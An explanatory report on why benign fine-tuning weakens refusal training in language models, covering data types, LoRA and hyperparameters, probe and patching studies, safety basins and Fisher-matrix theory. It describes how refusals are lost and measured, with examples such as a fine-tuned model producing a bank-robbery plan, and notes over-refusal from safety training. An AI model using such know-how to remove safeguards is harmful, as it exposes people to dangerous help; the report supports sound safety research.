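# How fine-tuning method and hyperparameters affect the loss of safety training in large language models

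## Safety training, fine-tuning and the settings a developer chooses

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to fit it to one job or style of answering. Developers often fine-tune chat models that have already been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when none of the new examples involve harm. How much it weakens depends on the data, which weights the training changes, and how large and numerous the changes are.

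In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with eight billion weights, for instructions on robbing a bank. It answered "I can't fulfill that request." They then trained it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, using 200 small updates. When they asked again, the model produced a numbered plan.

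One request proves little, so the researchers also put 288 harmful requests to the model before and after training. Before, it helped with 0.7% of them. After training on Alpaca or on either of two similar instruction sets, it helped with 34% to 59%, depending on the set and on the random seed. (The same amount of training on school maths problems left its refusals in place, so the kind of data matters a great deal.)

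In this report, safety training means teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. The aligned model is the safety-trained chat model before fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning, as in the bank-robbery case, uses data with no harmful requests or answers.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing. At that stage it will continue almost any text, including a harmful question. Refusals come from later stages, called post-training, whose methods differ between developers. According to the technical reports that Cao and colleagues collected, Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce model answers, and then with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse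 one. Alibaba used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Qwen3-32B.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of OpenAI's safety training. In the first, the developers attach the written safety policy to a prompt and have a reasoning model answer it. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train on the remaining answers, so that the model learns to answer as if it had read the policy. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring model grades them. Older refusal training graded an answer by whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the grade to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A clearly unsafe answer therefore scores zero however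 helpful it is, and a safe but curt refusal scores low.

The change was made because refusal training had tied o3's refusals to how a request looks. Yuan and colleagues show that o3, the earlier model, answered a question about igniting fireworks material when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

Such refusals take little data to produce. In an experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on 256 safety examples with a bare statement of refusal cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, to 3%. But the model also refused about half of a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. This over-refusal got worse with 1,024 such examples, when the model answered only 24% of the harmless questions. When 256 examples gave the reasons for refusing without the stock statement,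 the model answered 71% of the harmless questions at a similar level of safety.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that over-refusal is a side effect of safety measures in general. When Meta's engineers used a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to filter the inputs and outputs of their largest model, violations in English fell by 86% and false refusals roughly doubled. Fine-tuning the chat model leaves this filter unchanged, but it alters the weights that trained refusals share with the model's other abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic.

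### What supervised fine-tuning does

Most developers who adapt a chat model use supervised fine-tuning. They collect pairs of a request $x$ and a desired answer $y$, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The quantity that training reduces is the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

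Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss, but at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training therefore has the largest effect where the model's own answer would have differed most from the one in the data.

The fine-tuning loss is calculated only from the answers in the fine-tuning set. If none of them are refusals, the loss does not rise when the model stops refusing, but it does not directly penalise refusals either. Any change in refusals is a side effect of changing weights that they share with other behaviour.

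The change itself is a short step against the gradient, the list of slopes that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. Nearly everyone uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which replaces the raw gradient with a running average of recent gradients divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. As a result, each weight moves by an amount on the order of the learning rate, whatever the scale of its gradient.

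### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning applies this update to every weight of the model. For a large model, this takes a lot of computing resources, and it produces a complete new copy for each task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the original weights and learns a small set of added ones, typically less than 1% of the total, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

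The most common method of this kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W_0$ alone and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, and the developer sets the constant $\alpha$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero at first and training starts exactly at the aligned model.

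Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 entries of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models of seven or eight billion weights. With LoRA at rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 entries each, 131,072 together, or one for every 128 in the original. LoRA also saves a lot of memory, because Adam stores two running averages for each weight it trains. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) names that storage as one of the main reasons for using LoRA. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

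At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have under 1% as many entries as $W$, but their product $BA$ is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and adding it can change every entry of $W$. The rank limits how complicated that change can be. $A$ reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and $B$ computes the whole correction to the output from those 16. This is a real restriction, but the bank-robbery model was a rank-16 LoRA model, so a rank-16 change is evidently enough to remove a refusal.

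A developer who uses LoRA also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different positions in the text. Cao and colleagues did the same, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared adapting two of the attention matrices with adapting all the linear layers. The developer also sets the constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 32$ and $r = 16$, as in the bank-robbery run, the factor in front of $BA$ is 2. Hu and colleagues found that tuning $\alpha$ under Adam has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate, so a reported LoRA learning rate is incomplete without its $\alpha$.

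### The other settings

The remaining choices concern the size, number and timing of the updates. Developers call these settings hyperparameters because they are fixed in advance rather than learned during training.

- The learning rate scales the size of each weight update.
- The effective batch size is the number of examples averaged into one update, gradient accumulation included.
- An epoch is one pass through the fine-tuning data.
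- Warm-up is the opening stretch of a run, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value.
- Weight decay shrinks each trained weight slightly toward zero at every update.

Gradient accumulation means adding up gradients over several small batches before updating the weights, so that a smaller machine can train with a large effective batch size. Eight examples on each of two processors, accumulated over five passes, give an effective batch size of 80. The number of updates is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the effective batch size. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples from Alpaca, less than one epoch, in batches of 8, which gives 200 updates. Their LoRA learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-4}$, with warm-up over the first 3% of the run (six updates) and a gradual decline afterwards. For full fine-tuning they used a rate ten times lower.

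In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward the aligned model's weights. In LoRA, it shrinks $A$ and $B$, and therefore their product, which moves $W$ back toward $W_0$, the aligned model's matrix.

As Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out, developers usually pick the values that give the best loss or accuracy on held-out examples of the new task. This procedure doesn't measure refusals, so two settings with the same task accuracy rank equally, even if one of them has removed most of the model's safety training.

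### Names for what is lost, and ways to count it

Catastrophic forgetting is an old machine learning term for the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, apply it to safety, treating refusals as the earlier skill and the developer's data as the new task. The term describes the loss of refusals without specifying whether the model can no longer recognise a harmful request or recognises it and answers anyway.

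There are two common ways to put a number on the loss. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful test requests that the model helps with. Cao and colleagues had a second language model sort each answer into refusal, deflection (a lecture, say, or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text, and counted only compliance. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests whose answers a given scoring rule counts as unsafe. Kim and colleagues write it as

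$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} S(f_\theta(h_i))$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_K$ are the requests, $f_\theta(h_i)$ is the model's answer, and $S$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. The word "attack" comes from research on tricking models. In fine-tuning studies there is often no trick at all, and the requests are plain questions.

The measured rate depends on how $S$ classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The simplest method is keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and as unsafe otherwise. The alternative is to have a language model judge the answer. The two methods can disagree, and both have known faults, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

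### The 2023 discovery

The finding that benign data can weaken refusals dates back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023). Much of that paper concerns people who try to remove safety training, but its last set of experiments tested what happens when a developer has no such intention.

The researchers fine-tuned two leading chat models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's online service, where the number of epochs was the only setting they controlled. For Llama, they updated all the weights. They used two datasets for both models: Alpaca, whose 52,000 answers came from an earlier OpenAI model, and Dolly, about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. For Llama they added LLaVA-Instruct, 80,000 instructions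 about images, and connected the model to an image encoder. To imitate a developer who had not considered safety, they removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca (1,902) and Dolly (387) before training. This makes the test somewhat harsher than using the public datasets unchanged.

Each run lasted one epoch. For Llama, the learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the batch size was 128, both from the official guidelines. The team tested safety with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that got a 5.

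| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly within a model because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Each comparison kept that prompt fixed, so it cannot explain the rise. The team also tested the Alpaca models on the 520 requests in AdvBench, scoring the answers by keyword matching. The rate rose from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 5.2% for Llama. Llama's loss of safety looks only a third as large on this test as it did with the other requests and scoring rule.

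Fine-tuning weakened refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than refusals in other categories, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered those four categories less thoroughly, but could not check this.

They suggested that the overall loss of safety might come from catastrophic forgetting, or from a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in which training a model to be more helpful makes it less harmless. Their experiments did not test either explanation.

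### Inherent, or a matter of settings?

The 2023 results from Qi and colleagues support two possible explanations for the loss of safety training. The first is that the loss is inherent to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes shared weights and refusals are fragile, so teaching a model a new task makes it less safe. The team observed the loss at officially recommended settings, which supports this explanation. The second is that the loss comes mostly from how the fine-tuning is done. When the team varied only the learning rate and batch size, with the same Llama model and Alpaca data, the harmfulness rate after one epoch ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%, which suggests that the developer's choice of settings causes at least part of the loss.

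Kim and colleagues later argued outright for the second reading. By carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, they reduced Llama-2's attack success rate after benign fine-tuning from 16% to about 5%, without adding safety data or lowering the quality of its answers. That rate is still above the 0% that the aligned model scored on AdvBench in the 2023 tests, so the result doesn't rule out that some loss of safety is unavoidable.

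The original experiments could not show whether learning a useful task requires losing refusals, because they included no such task. Alpaca is a general set of instructions, and both models could already follow instructions. Fine-tuning on it lowered their general performance, which Qi and colleagues had expected, since they were using Alpaca only as a stand-in for a developer's data. Experiments in which refusals survive can also be uninformative, because any model will keep its refusals if the learning rate is so low that the model hardly changes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that fine-tuning experiments should start from a specific capability goal. If two settings teach the new task equally well but one keeps more refusals, the extra loss under the other setting was not necessary for learning the task.

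## When and why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Alpaca and Dolly, the two text datasets in the 2023 experiments, are general collections of instructions. Most developers want to fine-tune for something narrower, such as answering medical questions or writing one kind of code. Whether their models' refusals weaken as much depends mainly on their data.

### Which data weaken refusals

Cao and colleagues compared datasets across 138 fine-tuned models. They produced 105 of these by training seven chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on each of five datasets, using three random seeds per dataset and the same LoRA recipe as in the bank-robbery example. They produced another 15 by applying that recipe to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for any one token, and the remaining 18 by full fine-tuning of two of the models on three of the datasets.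 The researchers counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 runs.

For the 105 LoRA runs of the seven main models, the outcome depended heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Content | Runs that weakened refusal | Median change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | everyday instructions | 21 of 21 | +22 points |
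| Dolly | instructions written by company employees | 18 of 21 | +22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | programming instructions | 15 of 21 | +15 points |
| GSM8K | school maths problems | 3 of 21 | about 0 |
| MedQA | medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | −1 point |

Every run in the table used the same learning rate, batch size and number of updates, so those settings cannot explain the gap between Alpaca and MedQA. Subject matter doesn't explain it well either. Programming exercises have about as little to do with crime as school maths does, yet fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca raised the harmful compliance of Mistral's Ministral-8B from 24% to between 77% and 92%.

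Cao and colleagues classify Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca as instruction-style data, and GSM8K and MedQA as task-style data. In an instruction-style set, users may ask for almost anything and get it immediately, and a harmful request fits that pattern. Exam questions look different, so learning to answer them may not carry over to harmful requests. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the form of the data while holding the content fixed.

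The rule also has exceptions. Three GSM8K runs weakened refusal, all of them with OLMo-2-13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its harmful compliance rose from 1% to between 24% and 36% in these runs, compared with 7% to 12% after Code-Alpaca.

A model can keep its refusals after fine-tuning on a general instruction set. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on samples of ORCA, a collection of instructions that GPT-4 had answered with detailed explanations. Attack success, measured by keyword matching, was 0% after training on 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000, compared with 16% for Dolly and 18% for Alpaca at similar dataset sizes.

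It is unclear why ORCA differs from the other two datasets. Kim and colleagues compared all three with a public safety dataset and found ORCA the most similar, but its similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they considered too low to fully explain the difference.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that refusals break more easily when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used to train the model to refuse. Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so the researchers built their own aligned models from the base version of Llama-2-7B. They trained each model on ordinary conversations mixed with safe answers to harmful prompts. For one model they chose the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, for another the 5,000 least similar, and for a third a random 5,000.

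All three models started with a harmfulness score of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score was 44.7% for the model with the most similar safety data, 41.3% for the one with randomly chosen data and 39.7% for the one with the least similar data. The choice of safety data had a modest effect. Using the whole pool of about 7,700 safety examples helped more, with a score of 32.3%.

The same experiment complicates the division into instruction-style and task-style data. Fine-tuning on SAMSum, a narrow task dataset of chat conversations with summaries, raised the harmfulness score of the model with the full safety set from 3.3% to 29.7%, nearly as much as Alpaca did. These home-made models had much simpler safety training than a commercial chat model, which may be why a narrow task was enough. Together with the OLMo result, this suggests that a dataset that is safe for one aligned model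 may not be safe for another.

Individual examples within a dataset also differ in how much they weaken refusals. When Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca examples by the model's internal representation of each one, the groups corresponded to question formats. Fine-tuning on questions that ask for a list was especially damaging to Llama-2's refusals, and the same pattern appeared with Dolly. A developer whose data consist largely of short list answers therefore has more reason to check refusals, even if the topics are harmless.

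### What the model still recognises

A fine-tuned model may answer a harmful request because it no longer recognises the request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. The refusal rate does not distinguish these cases. Cao and colleagues separated them with probes, which are simple formulas that estimate one property from a model's internal numbers.

1. They collected 720 harmful and 720 harmless requests, and set aside 288 of each for testing.
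2. They ran the rest through the aligned model and recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes on to the next, at two positions. One was the last token of the request. The other was the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow a request and hand the turn to the model. The model computes the first token of its answer from the state at this position.
3. For every layer and position they fitted a logistic regression, which combines the numbers into one score that is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
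4. They froze these probes and applied them, unchanged, to the same layers and positions of every fine-tuned model.
5. They compared how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless test requests lay before and after fine-tuning.

The distance between the two groups is $d'$, and the share of it that survives is the retention:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{aligned}}}$$

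Here $\mu$ is the average score of a group and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread within the groups. A retention of 1 means the old probe works as well on the fine-tuned model as on the aligned one. For each model, the researchers report the median over the deeper layers.

Freezing the probe makes the test strict, because the probe then works only if the fine-tuned model still represents harmfulness the way the aligned model did. A probe retrained on each fine-tuned model would find the information even if fine-tuning had moved it.

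At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a Ministral model that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. For a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the frozen probe scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time.

The change appeared at the last template token, where median retention was 0.38 when fine-tuning had weakened refusal and 0.87 when it had not. Using the aligned model's cut-off between harmful and harmless requests, the probe now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, which stayed in place. On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful request, the bank-robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, but only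 to 1.01 after training on GSM8K.

This drift closely matches the change in behaviour. Within each of the eight models, every run that weakened refusal retained less at the last template token than every run that did not. Across all 138 runs, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87. The pattern also holds for individual requests. In runs that weakened refusal, harmful requests that the model then answered had a median score of 0.39 on the same scale, and those it refused had a median of 0.62. In the Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the last template token but rose slightly at the end of the request, and the model answered it.

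So the fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction has less influence on how it starts its answer. Tests of the aligned models on harmless requests written to sound harmful support this reading. Probes at the last template token misclassified 47% to 83% of these requests as harmful, while probes at the end of the request misclassified only 1% to 6%. Aligned models tend to refuse such requests, so the score at the last template token seems to reflect the model's tendency to refuse more than its judgement of the content, and benign fine-tuning lowers that tendency.

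Some of the drift is unrelated to safety. Every fine-tuning run trains the model on how to begin an answer, so the state at the last template token is bound to change. To measure this effect, the researchers froze a probe for whether a request is longer than usual. Its retention at that token also fell, to 0.72 in runs that kept refusal and 0.58 in runs that weakened it. But the harmfulness probe was much better at ranking a model's runs by their loss of refusals.

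The near-perfect scores at the end of the request are also probably inflated, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and a probe can pick up the style of a collection. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the aligned models. In runs that had weakened refusal, median retention on these requests fell to 0.84 at the end of the request and was 0.46 at the last template token. Retention was still higher at the end of the request, but the claim that nothing is lost there holds only for the original test set.

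### Whether the change causes the lost refusals

A probe shows that a formula can extract harmfulness from the hidden state, but not whether the later layers use that information. The drift at the last template token could also be a by-product rather than a cause. If fine-tuning makes the model more likely to open with "1." than with "I can't", the state from which it computes that opening must change, whatever caused the new opening. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim for either token position.

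To show what causes the loss of refusals, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether refusals return. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with activation patching in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave the same harmful request to an aligned Llama-3.1-8B and to a copy fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. Then they copied the hidden state at the last input position from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the refusal margin, which is the score of the most likely refusing first word minus that of the most likely complying one.

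Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin, but this does not establish Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the final layer is the main cause of the change in behaviour. After that layer, only a rescaling step and one matrix stand between the hidden state and the scores of the possible next words, so copying the state almost guarantees the same first word. The effect in earlier layers is more informative, and it was smaller and grew with depth. Cao and colleagues found that models that had lost refusals began to differ from those that had not between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. The damage therefore seems to build up over the second half of the network.

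Guo and colleagues got better evidence from a simpler intervention. They started the fine-tuned model's answer with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" and let the model continue. They tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had received extra safety training before being fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on only 256 extra examples. The stock opening contains no information about what is harmful, and the intervention changed no weights. Much of the lost safety therefore depended on the first few words of the answer, though about a third of the requests still got through in the second model.

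Retraining results also suggest that the fine-tuned models could still recognize harmful requests. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0%. That is probably too few to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful, but it can easily be enough to teach it to start with a refusal again.

### The safety basin

The probes and patches describe what changes in the model's internal states. A separate line of work looks at the weights, and asks how far they can move before refusals fail. It goes back to Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, who changed the weights of aligned models at random, without any training. They drew a random direction $\hat d$, scaled it to the size of each layer's weights, and measured the attack success rate $S$ at increasing distances $\alpha$ from the aligned weights $\theta$:

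$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat d)$$

The researchers perturbed the weights of two Llama chat models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and used keyword matching to measure how often the models refused 80 harmful requests. Close to the aligned weights, the perturbed models refused as reliably as the originals. Beyond a certain distance, refusals vanished almost at once, in a drop that the researchers compare to a step. They named the region where refusals remained reliable the safety basin. General capability declined gradually from the start.

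*AsFT* (2025) later formally defined the basin as the set of perturbations, up to a maximum size along random directions, that keep attack success below a chosen threshold. The basin's width differs between models, which testing only the unperturbed aligned models would not have shown. All four models in the original study complied with fewer than 3% of AdvBench requests before any perturbation, but Llama-3-8B stayed safe over a much larger region than Vicuna-7B, and the larger models tested had wider basins.

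On this account, fine-tuning weakens refusals by moving the model past the edge of the basin. However, Peng and colleagues used harmful examples in their fine-tuning experiments, so they did not test whether benign data has the same effect.

Kim and colleagues applied the idea to benign fine-tuning in two tests. In the first, they added random Gaussian noise to the weights of an aligned model, raising its standard deviation in steps from 0.001 to 0.006. At about 0.004 the model had stopped refusing, while its score for useful answers was still declining slowly, so refusals are easier to destroy by accident than usefulness.

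The second test used actual fine-tuned models. Attack success tended to rise with the distance between a model's weights and the original ones. Mixing the original weights back into a fine-tuned model, which shortens that distance without changing its direction, lowered attack success again. Both results are consistent with a safe basin around the original weights, and they suggest keeping the weights close to their original values during fine-tuning.

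### How far the weights move, and in which direction

Distance alone is not a reliable guide. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar-exam questions under many combinations of settings. They tested nine earlier abilities, including refusing harmful prompts and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Some runs lost more than 12 points on average, which the researchers call catastrophic forgetting, while others lost almost nothing.

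Researchers tracked how far the weights had moved, hoping to find a warning sign that didn't require testing the old abilities. They measured the sum of all the changes, the straight-line distance and the largest single change, each in absolute and relative terms. None of these measures noticeably distinguished the catastrophic runs from the others.

The paper reports this null result in one sentence, without figures, and the result concerns an average over nine abilities, not refusals alone. It doesn't refute the correlation that Kim and colleagues found. But that correlation could arise even if distance itself did little harm, because a higher learning rate both moves the weights further and weakens refusals.

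The table of datasets above gives another reason for doubt. The Alpaca and GSM8K runs used the same learning rate and 200 updates each, so their weights could have changed by the same amount. Yet Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after the Alpaca runs and 0.3% after the GSM8K runs.

A rough calculation makes the point more sharply. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, in batches of 20, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. That is 25 updates. With the usual Adam optimiser each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so hardly any weight can have moved further than

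$$25 \times 5 \times 10^{-5} = 0.00125$$

Attack success rose from 7% to 64%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only five points. Random noise does far less damage to safety, even when the typical change to a weight is more than twice as large as the largest change that fine-tuning could have made. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench when noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 is added to every weight. The two studies used different test requests and scoring, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

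Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain why random changes are so harmless. Near the aligned weights, they approximate the loss of a safety skill by

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's answers respond to a small step in each direction. If a few directions have very large values in $F$ and the rest have values near zero, only movement along those few matters. For a random step of length $\eta$ in a model with $n$ weights, the expected loss is

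$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\, \mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ adds up the sensitivities of all directions. Dividing by $n$, which runs to billions, makes the result tiny. If 1,000 directions out of eight billion were sensitive, about one eight-millionth of a random step's squared length would lie in them. A basin measured with random noise is therefore much wider than the room that fine-tuning really has.

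Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can move the weights along the sensitive directions even if the first step avoids them. The gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path toward those directions. Under their assumptions, movement along the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time $t$, and the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least with $t^4$. At the $t^4$ rate, doubling the training time would multiply the early loss of safety by 16.

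The theory would explain why refusals can seem stable for a while and then give way, but it depends on certain conditions. Springer and colleagues assume for simplicity that the aligned model is exactly optimal for the skill, though they note that their main results also hold under weaker local conditions. The new task's curvature must also push toward the sensitive directions. They describe the loss as structurally inevitable when their conditions hold. Fine-tuning on ORCA and MedQA left refusals almost untouched, so the conditions evidently don't always hold, or hold too weakly to matter. Their paper opens with maths problems as an example of benign data that break safety, but in the 138-model study the maths dataset GSM8K did so in only one model out of eight.

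Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured the direction of the drift during actual training. They first made two reference directions. The "danger" direction runs from the aligned model's weights to those of a copy trained on unsafe answers, and the "safety" direction runs to those of a copy given more safety training. During benign fine-tuning they then calculated, at each step $t$, how far the weights had moved along each one:

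$$p(t) = \langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \hat V \rangle$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_t$ are the weights at the start and at step $t$, and $\hat V$ is the reference direction scaled to length 1. In all six combinations of three models and two datasets (Alpaca and Dolly), movement along the danger direction grew steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or slightly below it.

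Safety did not decline in step with this drift. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, the drift was fastest early on, but a reward model's safety rating of the answers fell only from about 5 to 4. The rating then fell sharply to below 1 as the drift slowed. This looks like a basin with an edge, measured this time along a direction that training actually takes. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such edge when trained on Alpaca, and its safety declined more evenly.

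The name "danger direction" may be too strong. Wang and colleagues derived this direction from supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, the same method used in benign fine-tuning, but derived the safety direction from preference optimisation. Some of the drift toward danger during benign fine-tuning could therefore come from the shared training method rather than from anything harmful. The experiment also lacks a control, because both benign datasets are known to weaken refusals. Wang and colleagues did not test a dataset such as MedQA, which does not weaken refusals and ought to produce less drift.

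Their other experiment is more convincing. They scored each training example by how much further its update pointed along the danger direction than along the safety direction, and trained separate models on groups of 1,000 examples, ranging from the highest scores to the lowest. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, attack success was 66% with the highest-scoring group and 0.4% with the lowest. Group size and training settings were identical, so the difference must come from the examples. In 10 of 12 comparisons, attack success fell at every step from the highest group to the lowest. The scores also carried over from one model to another, which suggests that a developer could screen a dataset with a small model before training a large one.

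Researchers dispute whether some benign examples do damage because their gradients oppose the effects of safety training, an idea called gradient conflict. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that each of two methods ranked lowest for conflict. Attack success still reached 53% to 55% with one method and 62% to 71% with the other, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. They conclude that conflict makes the loss of safety training worse but is not necessary for it. However, when Wang and colleagues tried essentially the same two methods, attack success fell steadily from the group ranked riskiest to the group ranked safest in only one of 12 cases. Guo and colleagues may therefore have shown that these rankings measure conflict poorly, not that conflict is unnecessary.

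Their own explanation is that safety depends on a few sensitive directions near the model's output. They estimated the Fisher matrix from the gradients $g_i$ of the log-probability of a refusal, over $N = 100$ harmful requests,

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

and took its largest eigenvalue, the response in the most sensitive direction, as the "sharpness" of each block of weights. In the original model, the top direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, against 27% for science questions. Extra safety training made the refusal landscape about a hundred times flatter in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then made it 11.2 times sharper in the last layer's output matrix, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

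The concentration in few directions agrees with the theory of Springer and colleagues. The rise in sharpness is harder to interpret, because part of it comes from how the team measured it. When a model is nearly certain to refuse, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is close to zero, so the landscape looks flat. Once fine-tuning has made refusal less likely, the gradient grows. The rise in sharpness may therefore be as much a result of lost refusals as a cause of them. But this would not explain why the middle layers became even flatter while the last ones sharpened, so the finding that the change concentrates near the output has some independent support.

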